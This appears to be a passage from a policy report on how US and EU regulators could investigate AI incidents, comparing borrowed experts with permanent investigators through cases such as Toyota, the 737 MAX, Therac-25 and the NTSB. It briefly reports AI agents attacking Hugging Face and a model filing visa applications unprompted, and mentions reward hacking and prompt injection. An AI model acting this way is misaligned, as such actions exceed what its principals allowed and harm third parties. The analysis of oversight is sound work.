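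The Audi inquiry of the 1980s had needed very different experts. Owners reported unintended acceleration at a rate of 556 per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 for all makes. The investigators measured the driver's compartment, studied the ages of Audi drivers, and suspected that an unfamiliar arrangement of seat and pedals had led people to press the wrong pedal. If NHTSA had built a permanent team around that case, it would have had experts in pedal layout but none who could read Toyota's code.

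The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012) makes the general argument. The committee observed that NHTSA "could not respond convincingly" to public concern about Toyota's throttle and had needed NASA's help. It thought it unreasonable to expect the agency to recruit and keep specialists in every part of such a fast-growing field. The committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, called that expectation "unrealistic" (Claims Journal, 2012).

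The committee proposed a standing technical advisory panel, with members from software and systems engineering, human factors (the study of how people interact with machines) and electronics hardware. NHTSA would consult it on regulations, research and defect investigations. The members would already know the agency when an incident occurred, and could help it decide which other specialists to call. The transport department's inspector general had recommended in 2011 that NHTSA establish a systematic process for seeking outside help with investigations.

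The National Academies did not see outside experts as a substitute for the agency's own, and also told NHTSA to review what capabilities its defects office would need as cars came to depend on electronics. Later in 2012, Congress created a council on vehicle electronics and software inside NHTSA, partly to bring together expertise from across the agency. Because the council draws on existing staff, it can't supply skills that nobody at the agency has.

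AI incidents may vary even more than car defects. A regulator would need people who understand poisoned training data and prompt injection to investigate the financial assistant that recommended a fraudulent product. It would need biologists if a model had helped someone culture a pathogen, and vehicle engineers if an AI system had crashed a car.

The case for borrowing experts weakens as incidents become more common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AI investigations draw on 12 specialisms, that each case needs three of them for three months, and that a regulator has two serious cases a year. If it employed one person in each specialism and the work fell evenly, each would spend about six weeks a year on investigations. With 16 cases a year, all 12 would be busy all the time. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, the visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face all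 took place between May and August 2026. If events like these become routine, a regulator will have enough work for permanent investigators in at least the specialisms needed most often.

### Two reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, has long had a much larger technical staff for this work than NHTSA. The National Academies noted that the FAA's certification service had more than two dozen offices in 2012, with test pilots, safety engineers and specialists in fields such as flight loads and human factors. The FAA still brought in outsiders after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

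Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the aircraft's nose automatically when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines changed how the aircraft handled. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it could activate again five seconds after each correction by the pilots.

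Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated the accidents. The FAA had one team examine how it had come to approve the system and another examine whether Boeing's redesign was safe.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the original approval of the MAX. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of Brazil, China and the EU. The FAA chose staff who had played no part in certifying the MAX. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the team began work in late April or early May 2019, about a month before its charter became official. The members met in person for four weeks in total, spent two weeks intensively reviewing Boeing's certification records, and delivered their findings that October.

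The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and so could not independently judge Boeing's work on it. The design of MCAS had changed during development, but Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments to match. The certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. Even the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system, because the draft pilots' manual no longer described it.

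The FAA's own engineers had missed this, and a team made up mostly of borrowed experts worked it out in about five months. But several of the team's recommendations concerned permanent staff. Some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX, and the agency had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors. The team recommended a review of staffing in that office and more human factors experts. It evidently did not think the FAA could rely on outsiders to fill such gaps.

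The review also showed how a borrowed team can lack a skill it turns out to need. The FAA had asked whether the design was suitable for maintenance crews, but the team could not answer because none of its members had maintenance expertise. The charter did not require members to agree, and the 12 main recommendations are a compilation of their individual proposals. This allowed frank criticism but left the FAA to decide how much support each recommendation had.

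The second team, the Technical Advisory Board, evaluated Boeing's redesign, and the FAA used the board's findings to decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 12 members. Eight worked for the FAA but did not routinely work on certifying this aircraft. The others were a flight-controls specialist from NASA, a system safety engineer from the US Air Force, and two experts from the Volpe Center, the transport department's research centre, which, under an earlier name, had investigated the Audi 5000. One of the Volpe experts was a research psychologist who had also been an airline captain.

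The board reviewed Boeing's material from May 2019 to October 2020 and flew the new software in an engineering simulator. In the redesign, the flight computers compared readings from two sensors and switched MCAS off if the readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS could act only once each time the aircraft entered a steep angle, and it could no longer overpower the pilots' controls.

In May 2019 the board examined the software's certification records and found no problems with how the companies had developed the code. But the review assumed that the requirements given to the programmers were complete and final. A more detailed safety analysis later led Boeing to change the requirements and add more cross-checks. A software specialist can confirm that a program does what its designers asked without noticing that they asked for something dangerous, which is one reason the board also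 needed pilots and safety engineers.

The board listed 11 matters for Boeing and the FAA to resolve before the aircraft returned to service. For example, Boeing had not formally analysed how a failure of the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, might combine with a failure of MCAS. Boeing also had not established the root cause of two earlier design errors, so the board could not tell whether there were more like them. Boeing and the FAA resolved all 11 matters. The board also named eight longer-term matters, four of which were still open when it submitted its final report.

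The regulator's regular staff found one serious fault, and the board of specially assembled experts checked the fix. During certification tests, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing simulated failures in a flight computer's processor and memory, and the aircraft's nose went down in a way that the office judged unacceptable. Boeing reclassified these failures as catastrophic and made the two flight computers monitor each other. The board then tested the new monitors.

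BNN Bloomberg's *Independent Review of Boeing 737 Max Finds Design Changes Safe* reported an early version of the board's conclusion when Boeing still hoped to complete its fixes by the end of 2019. The final report, dated 18 November 2020, called the changes "compliant and safe" for a return to service, and the FAA lifted the grounding the same day. The 737 MAX review is a good precedent for borrowing individual experts to work with a regulator's own staff, but a weaker one for handing a whole investigation to another agency. The review also involved engineers who shared a profession with the regulator's staff, some of whom had worked with them before. A decade earlier, NASA's member of the board had led a joint team of NASA, FAA and Volpe experts on the causes of loss of control in large aircraft.

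### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left an estimated 50 million people without electricity. A computer fault had helped to hide the problem from people who might have stopped it. The control-room alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm failure. During that time three of the company's high-voltage lines failed, and the blackout began soon after 16:00.

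The two governments created a joint task force the next day, under the US energy secretary and Canada's minister of natural resources. Its three working groups, on the electric system, nuclear plants and security, drew on federal employees, state and provincial officials, and government contractors. The industry also helped, and NERC thanked more than 100 volunteers, besides its own staff, for taking part in the investigation. This arrangement was larger than a single regulator borrowing a team, and the industry's reliability standards were not legally enforceable at the time.

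At least one member of the electric system group, which traced how the outage began and spread, came from a national laboratory. Joseph Eto, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, worked with regulators and a utility executive, and the task force published the group's findings as joint work. The blackout is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory can achieve when a regulator gives it the technical investigation, as NHTSA did with NASA.

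The security group, which had to find out whether someone had attacked the grid's computers, made the clearest use of borrowed software experts. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, led its cyber analysis team. Al-Qaeda had reportedly claimed responsibility for the blackout, and the Blaster internet worm had appeared three days before it. The team interviewed software vendors and studied network modelling that compared the worm's spread with the outage.

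In the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the security group reported no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to the outage, but found that a software failure unrelated to any attack "may have significantly contributed". The vendor confirmed that it had sent the industry instructions for dealing with the problem, and a survey of Canadian electricity companies suggested that none used the software.

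The borrowed experts had answered the question about sabotage, but they did not explain why the program had failed. The security group had decided it did not need to analyse several kinds of computer records, including logs from the energy management systems that operators used to watch the grid. General Electric had made the alarm software and, like Toyota, knew its own code far better than anyone the government could send. It eventually traced the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes try to use the same data at once.

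Investigators of an AI incident will often need to determine whether an attacker directed the agent and, if not, why the model acted without instructions. Security experts may be able to answer the first question from logs, but the second could take much longer and require the developer's help.

To give the next investigation a better start, the task force recommended a standing framework for investigating blackouts, modeled on one that NASA created after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA used that framework immediately when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A regulator could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance whom it would borrow and on what terms.

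### Who could lend AI experts

In the US, the obvious agency to borrow experts from is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It has about $15 million for 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. House members had drafted one bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and another that would authorise $100 million.

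The centre is small, but its technical staff are widely considered among the best in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, and some of their skills closely match those needed in an investigation. The agent security team studies hijacked agents, poisoned data and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The applied systems team measures how AI performs in real use, including after release. The other four teams cover cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the general capabilities of new models, and partnerships with companies and universities. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026.

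A regulator that borrowed experts from CAISSI would normally pay for their work, so the number of people the centre can spare matters more than its budget. Theسame staff also test new models, help write voluntary standards and analyse foreign competitors. The government's AI Action Plan alone gave CAISSI 17 assignments.

CAISSI also has no legal power over AI companies, which let it test their models voluntarily. This is part of the case for borrowing, because a regulator such as NHTSA has the powers that CAISSI lacks. Together they could investigate in ways that neither could alone, provided that the incident falls within the regulator's remit. Many incidents would not, since the US has no general AI regulator.

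CAISI can reach a wider range of experts through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. When the Department of Commerce created the taskforce in November 2024, it included the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, its members came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

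The taskforce's members contribute expertise and equipment in fields such as nuclear security, biology, cyber security and critical infrastructure. They develop tests for AI models, assess national security risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a model misbehave or help an attacker. A regulator facing an unfamiliar incident could use the taskforce to find the right specialist quickly, but would still need a separate agreement with the agency or laboratory that employed the specialist.

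Britain's AI Security Institute could field a bigger team than CAISSI. Transformer put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, which would be nearly $90 million a year, and its staff at more than three times as many. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISSI had found. The companies chose what to publish, so these documents may understate CAISSI's work.

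The institute has no regulatory powers either, but it contributes to British regulators' work and has partnerships with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It also has an agreement with CAISSI to share research and testing. An American regulator could not order the institute's services under the Economy Act, which applies only between US agencies. But nine foreign authorities joined the 737 MAX review, so an international team is possible.

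The European Commission has the most explicit legal power to use outside experts. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the provider's documents do not show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse access.

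The experts can come from a scientific panel that the Act also created. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, each for a renewable two-year term. Members must have up-to-date expertise in AI and must be independent of every AI provider, which excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel resembles the standing panel that the National Academies wanted for NHTSA, but it can also play a part in investigations.

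Providers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the Commission should hear about at least some of the events that call for outside experts. To open an evaluation, the Commission would still have to show that the incident raised a question of compliance or systemic risk.

The Commission can also turn to its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. Since 2023 the centre has run the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose specialists help the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They analyse the systems that large platforms use to recommend and moderate content. The Commission's enforcement officials remain legally in charge while scientists from another department do the technical work, which is very close to how NHTSA borrowed experts.

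### Testing a model and investigating an incident

Most of these bodies are known mainly for testing models before release. Testers choose the conditions and try to find out what a model could do, whereas incident investigators have to explain what one system did on one occasion, using whatever evidence survives.

The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake show how investigating an incident differs from testing a model before release. Before release, a tester might build a practice form that fails to load and count how often the model looks for a real one. After the incident, an investigator would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, a record of the pages it visited and an explanation of why nobody stopped it between May and August. They would also have to interview the people who set up the task, some of whom might have reasons to be defensive. A company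 that volunteers its model for testing has usually agreed to the terms beforehand, but it may be much less cooperative after an incident that could lead to a penalty.

Some testing work carries over to incident investigation. Testers already know how to do the repeated runs investigators need to reproduce a behaviour. CAISSI's frontier assessment team builds systems for large, rapid evaluations. A body that tested a model before release may also have results that show whether the behaviour is new.

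Neither CAISSI's account of its teams nor the announcement of TRAINS lists incident investigation as an activity. The British institute is known for evaluations and research, and there appears to be no public case of any of the three investigating an AI incident at a regulator's request. Governments don't announce all such work, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. The Joint Research Centre has the most relevant experience because its specialists already support enforcement cases against companies, though they have mainly worked on online platforms. The EU's scientific panel is too new to have much of a record. A regulator that borrowed from any of these bodies today would get skilled testers, but many of them might be conducting their first investigation.

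### Whether physicists can investigate language models

Critics of borrowing object that the lending organizations have the wrong expertise. The national laboratories are known for physics and nuclear weapons, and expertise in those fields doesn't help explain why a language model ignores an instruction. NASA had long experience with software that controls machines, and it still relied heavily on Toyota's engineers. A weapons physicist would have less relevant experience when investigating a language model, and might depend on the developer even more.

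Defenders of borrowing can answer that an AI incident usually involves more than the model. If a chatbot gave someone instructions for making a toxin, a chemist has to judge whether they would have worked. If an agent interfered with a power station, an engineer has to work out how close it came to causing damage. The national laboratories already employ people with access to classified knowledge of weapons, which AI companies cannot easily do. The laboratories also have supercomputers and the staff to run them, and Transformer noted that the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

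The older cases partly support this answer. NASA's engineers were not car specialists, but they found the tin whisker in a Toyota pedal and showed what the resulting short circuit could do. On the 737 MAX board, a psychologist and a systems engineer worked with software certification specialists. These teams succeeded where they combined general methods with detailed knowledge of the product, and struggled where they lacked either.

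The methods that NASA used on Toyota's code are of little help with a model's weights, so a borrowed team would need at least some people who study language models. A regulator might find some through a standing panel that included university researchers, as the National Academies' proposal would allow. Within the US government, many such researchers work at CAISSI, so two serious incidents in the same month could leave two regulators competing for the same few people.

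## The case for permanent investigators, in the regulator or on an independent board

Regulators may have to compete for the same few specialists, so somebody needs to employ more of them before the next incident. One proposal is to put them inside each regulator, where they could also review products and help write rules. Another is to put them on an independent board that only investigates, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for transport accidents in the United States. Supporters of both proposals think the government needs people who already know the technology when an incident happens, even if others join them later.

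### What a regulator has to know before it asks for help

A borrowed team depends on the regulator's staff, who have to notice that a run of strange reports might have a software cause, turn that suspicion into a question engineers can answer, and later judge how far the evidence supports the answer. Advocates of in-house expertise argue that an agency without its own engineers will fail at one of these steps, however good the borrowed team is.

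The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, is the classic test of this argument. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold it to hospitals in Canada and the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

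The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive about a hundred times the intended dose. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

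After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the failure. It blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, modified it, and told users that the change had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor its Canadian counterpart found the software fault. In November the Canadian regulator asked for an extra hardware safeguard and some software changes, but AECL had not fitted the safeguard when two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses in March and April 1986.

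The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found what triggered the fault by working with the operator who had run both treatments. She had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software did not register the change. AECL's engineers reproduced the fault only after Hager told them that typing speed mattered.

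The FDA had little experience of software in medical devices, but after receiving AECL's report on the Tyler accidents, it declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. Over the following months it sent the plan back several times, asking for software documentation and a proper test plan. FDA staff conceded in an internal memo that the agency could expect the plan to fix the Tyler fault but could not vouch for the system as a whole.

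That caution was justified, because in January 1987 a different error caused another fatal overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not at zero. The counter returned to zero after every 256 steps, and the software then skipped the check. In February the FDA and the Canadian authorities told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. In July AECL submitted the fifth and last revision of its plan, which included hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software.

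The Therac-25 case only partly supports the argument for in-house experts. A software engineer at the FDA in 1985 might well have doubted AECL's explanation, since the company had never reproduced the fault it claimed to have fixed. But even without much expertise, the FDA asked good questions and recognised weak answers. The person who found the Tyler fault was neither a regulator nor a software specialist, but he had access to the machine and its operator. The Canadian regulator had a different weakness. It asked for a sensible safeguard before the Texas deaths but did not get it in time.

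### The FDA's software laboratory

The laboratories of the FDA's device centre later built up the expertise the agency had lacked. Their best-known software work was on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some of the faults were in software. In one, called key bounce, the pump registered a single key press as several, so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 could set the pump to 100.

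The laboratory's engineers used static analysis to look for errors in the pumps' source code. *Static Analysis of Medical Device Software Using CodeSonar* (2008), by Jetley and Jones of the FDA and Anderson of the software company GrammaTech, describes such work. NASA used the same tool, CodeSonar, on Toyota's throttle software two years later. The FDA laboratory also worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a generic model of a pump and its safety requirements, which manufacturers could use to check their designs.

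A permanent laboratory could do things that a team borrowed for one case could not. Its engineers saw pumps from many companies, so they could recognise recurring faults. When the FDA began its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative in April 2010, it offered to analyse manufacturers' code before they applied for approval. The agency could also act on what it learned, and that spring it ordered Baxter, a large manufacturer, to recall and destroy about 200,000 pumps after rejecting a repair schedule that would have run until 2013.

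It is hard to say how much of this was due to the laboratory. The Baxter order followed five years of complaints about batteries and other hardware as well as software, and the offer to analyse code was voluntary. Infusion pumps also suit a permanent team unusually well, because they are similar to one another and fail often, and 11,000 reports a year can easily keep a regulator's engineers busy.

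### The proposals in Congress

Bills proposed in Congress since the summer of 2026 would add much expertise to the government, nearly all of it in the Department of Commerce. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are sponsoring with Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described the plan on 19 November. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and could face civil penalties for violations.

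The draft text followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The evaluators would mainly do testing, but they could be very useful after an incident. They would already know the company's models and staff, and might know which records existed and how long the company kept them. A borrowed team has to learn all this from the developer, as NASA's engineers did from Toyota. The evaluators might also notice a near-miss that the company had not reported.

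The US nuclear regulator already stations resident inspectors at commercial power plants, where they observe daily operations and can respond at once when something goes wrong. It also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, because people who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions. Evaluators at an AI company would face a similar risk. After an incident, they might also have to explain why they had missed the warning signs in their own tests, in which case someone else would need to lead the investigation.

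The bill's delay is also a problem. Hashim and colleagues note that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028.

Two rival bills would leave more of the technical work outside government by relying on independent verification organisations to examine AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under either bill, the government would still need some experts of its own to judge the organisations' technical reports well.

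All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none is designed to build AI teams at NHTSA, the FDA or the other agencies that regulate particular products. If an AI system in a car or a medical device caused a death, the agency in charge might still have to borrow experts, though from a better-staffed department.

Earlier proposals took a similar approach. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would authorise much more money for the department's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. The department would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according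 to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to publish standards and guidelines for securing AI agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Standards could lead companies to keep better records, but they would not provide staff to examine those records.

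### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

A regulator's own experts have a conflict of interest, however skilled they are, because the regulator may have approved the product that failed, written weak rules for it or ignored earlier complaints. Partly for this reason, the FAA set up a separate review of how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Supporters of an independent board want investigations to be permanently separate from the regulator.

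Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. It made the board fully independent from 1975, reasoning that an agency could not investigate properly while it belonged to a department whose decisions might be at fault. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. In 2024 the board had about 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines.

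The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot write regulations, ground aircraft or fine anyone. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. The secretary can refuse them but must give reasons. Because the board enforces no rules, it has no earlier enforcement decisions to defend and can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer.

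The board does have strong powers to collect evidence. Its investigators may enter the site of an accident, examine wreckage and inspect records. It can issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can sometimes use the factual material that its investigators gather. This rule is meant to let the board state a cause without deciding who should pay.

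The board's staff of 400 can't include an expert on every aircraft engine and railway signal, so the board brings in the companies that made them. Under its party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations whose products, employees or activities were involved in the accident, if they can supply qualified technical staff. The FAA takes part in every aviation case by right. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages. The parties' engineers work in groups under the board's staff, for example on the engines or the flight recorders. They help establish the facts and may submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff analyse the facts and write the report without them.

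This system is quick and gives the board knowledge it could not get elsewhere, but it relies on engineers whose employers may soon face lawsuits. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that the board's staff were overstretched and that the parties' interests could conflict with the investigation. It recommended that the board make more use of independent outside experts, including those at NASA and in universities.

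The law allows the National Transportation Safety Board to use the staff, equipment and facilities of other federal agencies, with or without payment, and to hire temporary consultants. When a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston in January 2013, battery specialists at a US Navy laboratory helped the board investigate. A permanent board therefore borrows experts too, but its own investigators have usually run many cases before and know what to ask a specialist to do.

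### The board's experience with automated cars

The NTSB has also investigated accidents that would count as AI incidents. On 18 March 2018, Uber's automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the car's software did almost to the tenth of a second.

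The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each switch it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. When the system finally detected an emergency, it did not brake for another second, a delay Uber had added to avoid sudden stops for false alarms.

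The board named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and criticised Arizona's oversight of automated car testing. It asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but could not require it.

This is good evidence that a permanent board can investigate an AI system. The NTSB examined not only the operator's mistake but also the design decisions that made it so dangerous and the company's management. But Uber was a party to the investigation and supplied much of what the investigators needed. Its software also kept detailed records of how it had classified each object, whereas a language model leaves no equivalent record of why it chose an action.

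Tesla was less willing to cooperate. The board needed the company's help to read the car's data after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla published its own account of the driver's behaviour. The board removed Tesla as a party to the investigation, and Tesla replied that it had already decided to withdraw. The board could still demand evidence from Tesla, and it completed its report in 2020.

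### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried a similar approach in computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security established it the following year. The board had up to 20 members, all part-time, from federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers that the think tank CNAS published in November 2025.

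Its most influential report, published in April 2024, examined a breach of Microsoft's cloud systems. In May 2023, state-backed Chinese hackers had used a stolen key to forge proof of identity and read the email of senior US officials. The explanation Microsoft published that September was wrong, and the company corrected it shortly before the report appeared, after the board pressed it to. Even then, nobody could establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

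The board still called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and attributed the attack's success to a "cascade" of avoidable errors. Egan and colleagues argue that this public criticism held Microsoft to account in a way its own governance had not. The case also shows that an investigation can be worth doing even when the root cause remains unknown, as it often will in AI incidents.

But the board completed only three major investigations. It had few resources, and because it couldn't issue subpoenas, companies could decide how much to tell it. According to Egan and colleagues, this became a serious problem when the board began to examine Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telecommunications companies, and some companies grew reluctant to share information.

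The investigation was unfinished in January 2025, when the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members along with those of the department's other advisory committees. A deputy secretary later said that the board had been "going in the wrong direction" and that the department would reconstitute it at the right time. The board was easy to stop because it existed under an executive order and its members had other jobs to return to.

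A board that Congress creates by statute is harder to abolish, though the president may still be able to change its membership. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, but the agency and its investigators kept working.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Several researchers want such a body for AI. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) thought an investigative safety board would be useful even before the recent incidents with AI agents. Egan and colleagues have a more detailed plan for an AI Security Review Board, which would correct the main weaknesses of the cyber board. It would have enough full-time members from government and industry to run several investigations at once. It could issue subpoenas, but would offer companies some protection from liability in return for cooperation. It would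 also publish its criteria for choosing incidents and appointing members, and disclose as much as it could without revealing trade secrets or classified information.

The protection from liability would be controversial. Companies might speak more freely if their answers could not be used against them, but people harmed by an AI system could lose evidence for a lawsuit. By contrast, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If Congress adopted both ideas, it would have to decide how a board's evidence could be used.

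Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI also want a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, according to a Common Dreams report on their article. It would have subpoena power and could work with outside partners. This is close to the arrangement that lets the NTSB use Navy laboratories, and it would keep a role for borrowed experts under a permanent lead investigator.

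Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving one government agency much more power than the NTSB has. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. Suppose a developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur find and exploit security flaws, and an amateur then did so with the model's help. The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering this, even if the attack failed.

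The agency could help contain the incident and would have a legal right to investigate its cause. Ortega proposes giving it extensive black-box access, some white-box access, and the relevant documents and test results. He thinks the white-box access would speed up the black-box tests, but does not expect it to explain a model's decision, because current methods cannot do that reliably. Once the agency had identified a cause, it could order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, including companies that had not had an incident.

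Ortega bases the plan on US rules for nuclear power, dangerous biological research and aviation. In aviation, the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules. His agency would do both, so it could act on its findings without waiting for another body to agree. But it would also investigate failures that its own earlier orders might have caused. Congress made the NTSB independent to remove this kind of conflict. The proposal covers models already in public use, so it would not cover an incident during a company's internal tests, like the attack on Hugging Face.

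GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, starts from that gap. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Kara proposes extending reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

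He would require independent investigations of the more serious events. He would also specify which data developers must keep, require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent, and test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports. Developers would have to plan a fix for each failure, and somebody would check that they had carried it out. Most of these measures would help any outside investigator, whether a permanent board or a team on loan from a laboratory.

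The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to investigate. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argues that the government must examine systemic failures to arrive at meaningful regulation. Congressional committees can already issue subpoenas and hold public hearings, so they could begin without a new law. But they have few technical staff, and their members have political reasons to favour some findings over others. In the Toyota case, the committees left the technical questions to NHTSA and NASA.

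### Cost, caseload and overlap

The most common objection to permanent investigators is that they cost money even when nothing has gone wrong. Egan and colleagues estimated the full cost of one government AI specialist at about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, a team of 30 would cost a little over $10 million a year, excluding computing and outside contracts. Congress appropriated about the same amount for the Commerce Department's entire AI testing centre in 2026.

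Borrowing experts may not be cheaper, though. If all 36 people on NASA's Toyota team had worked full-time for ten months at the same rate, that one study would also have cost about $10 million. Many probably worked part-time, so it likely cost less, but a regulator that ordered two large studies a year could easily spend as much as it would on a permanent team.

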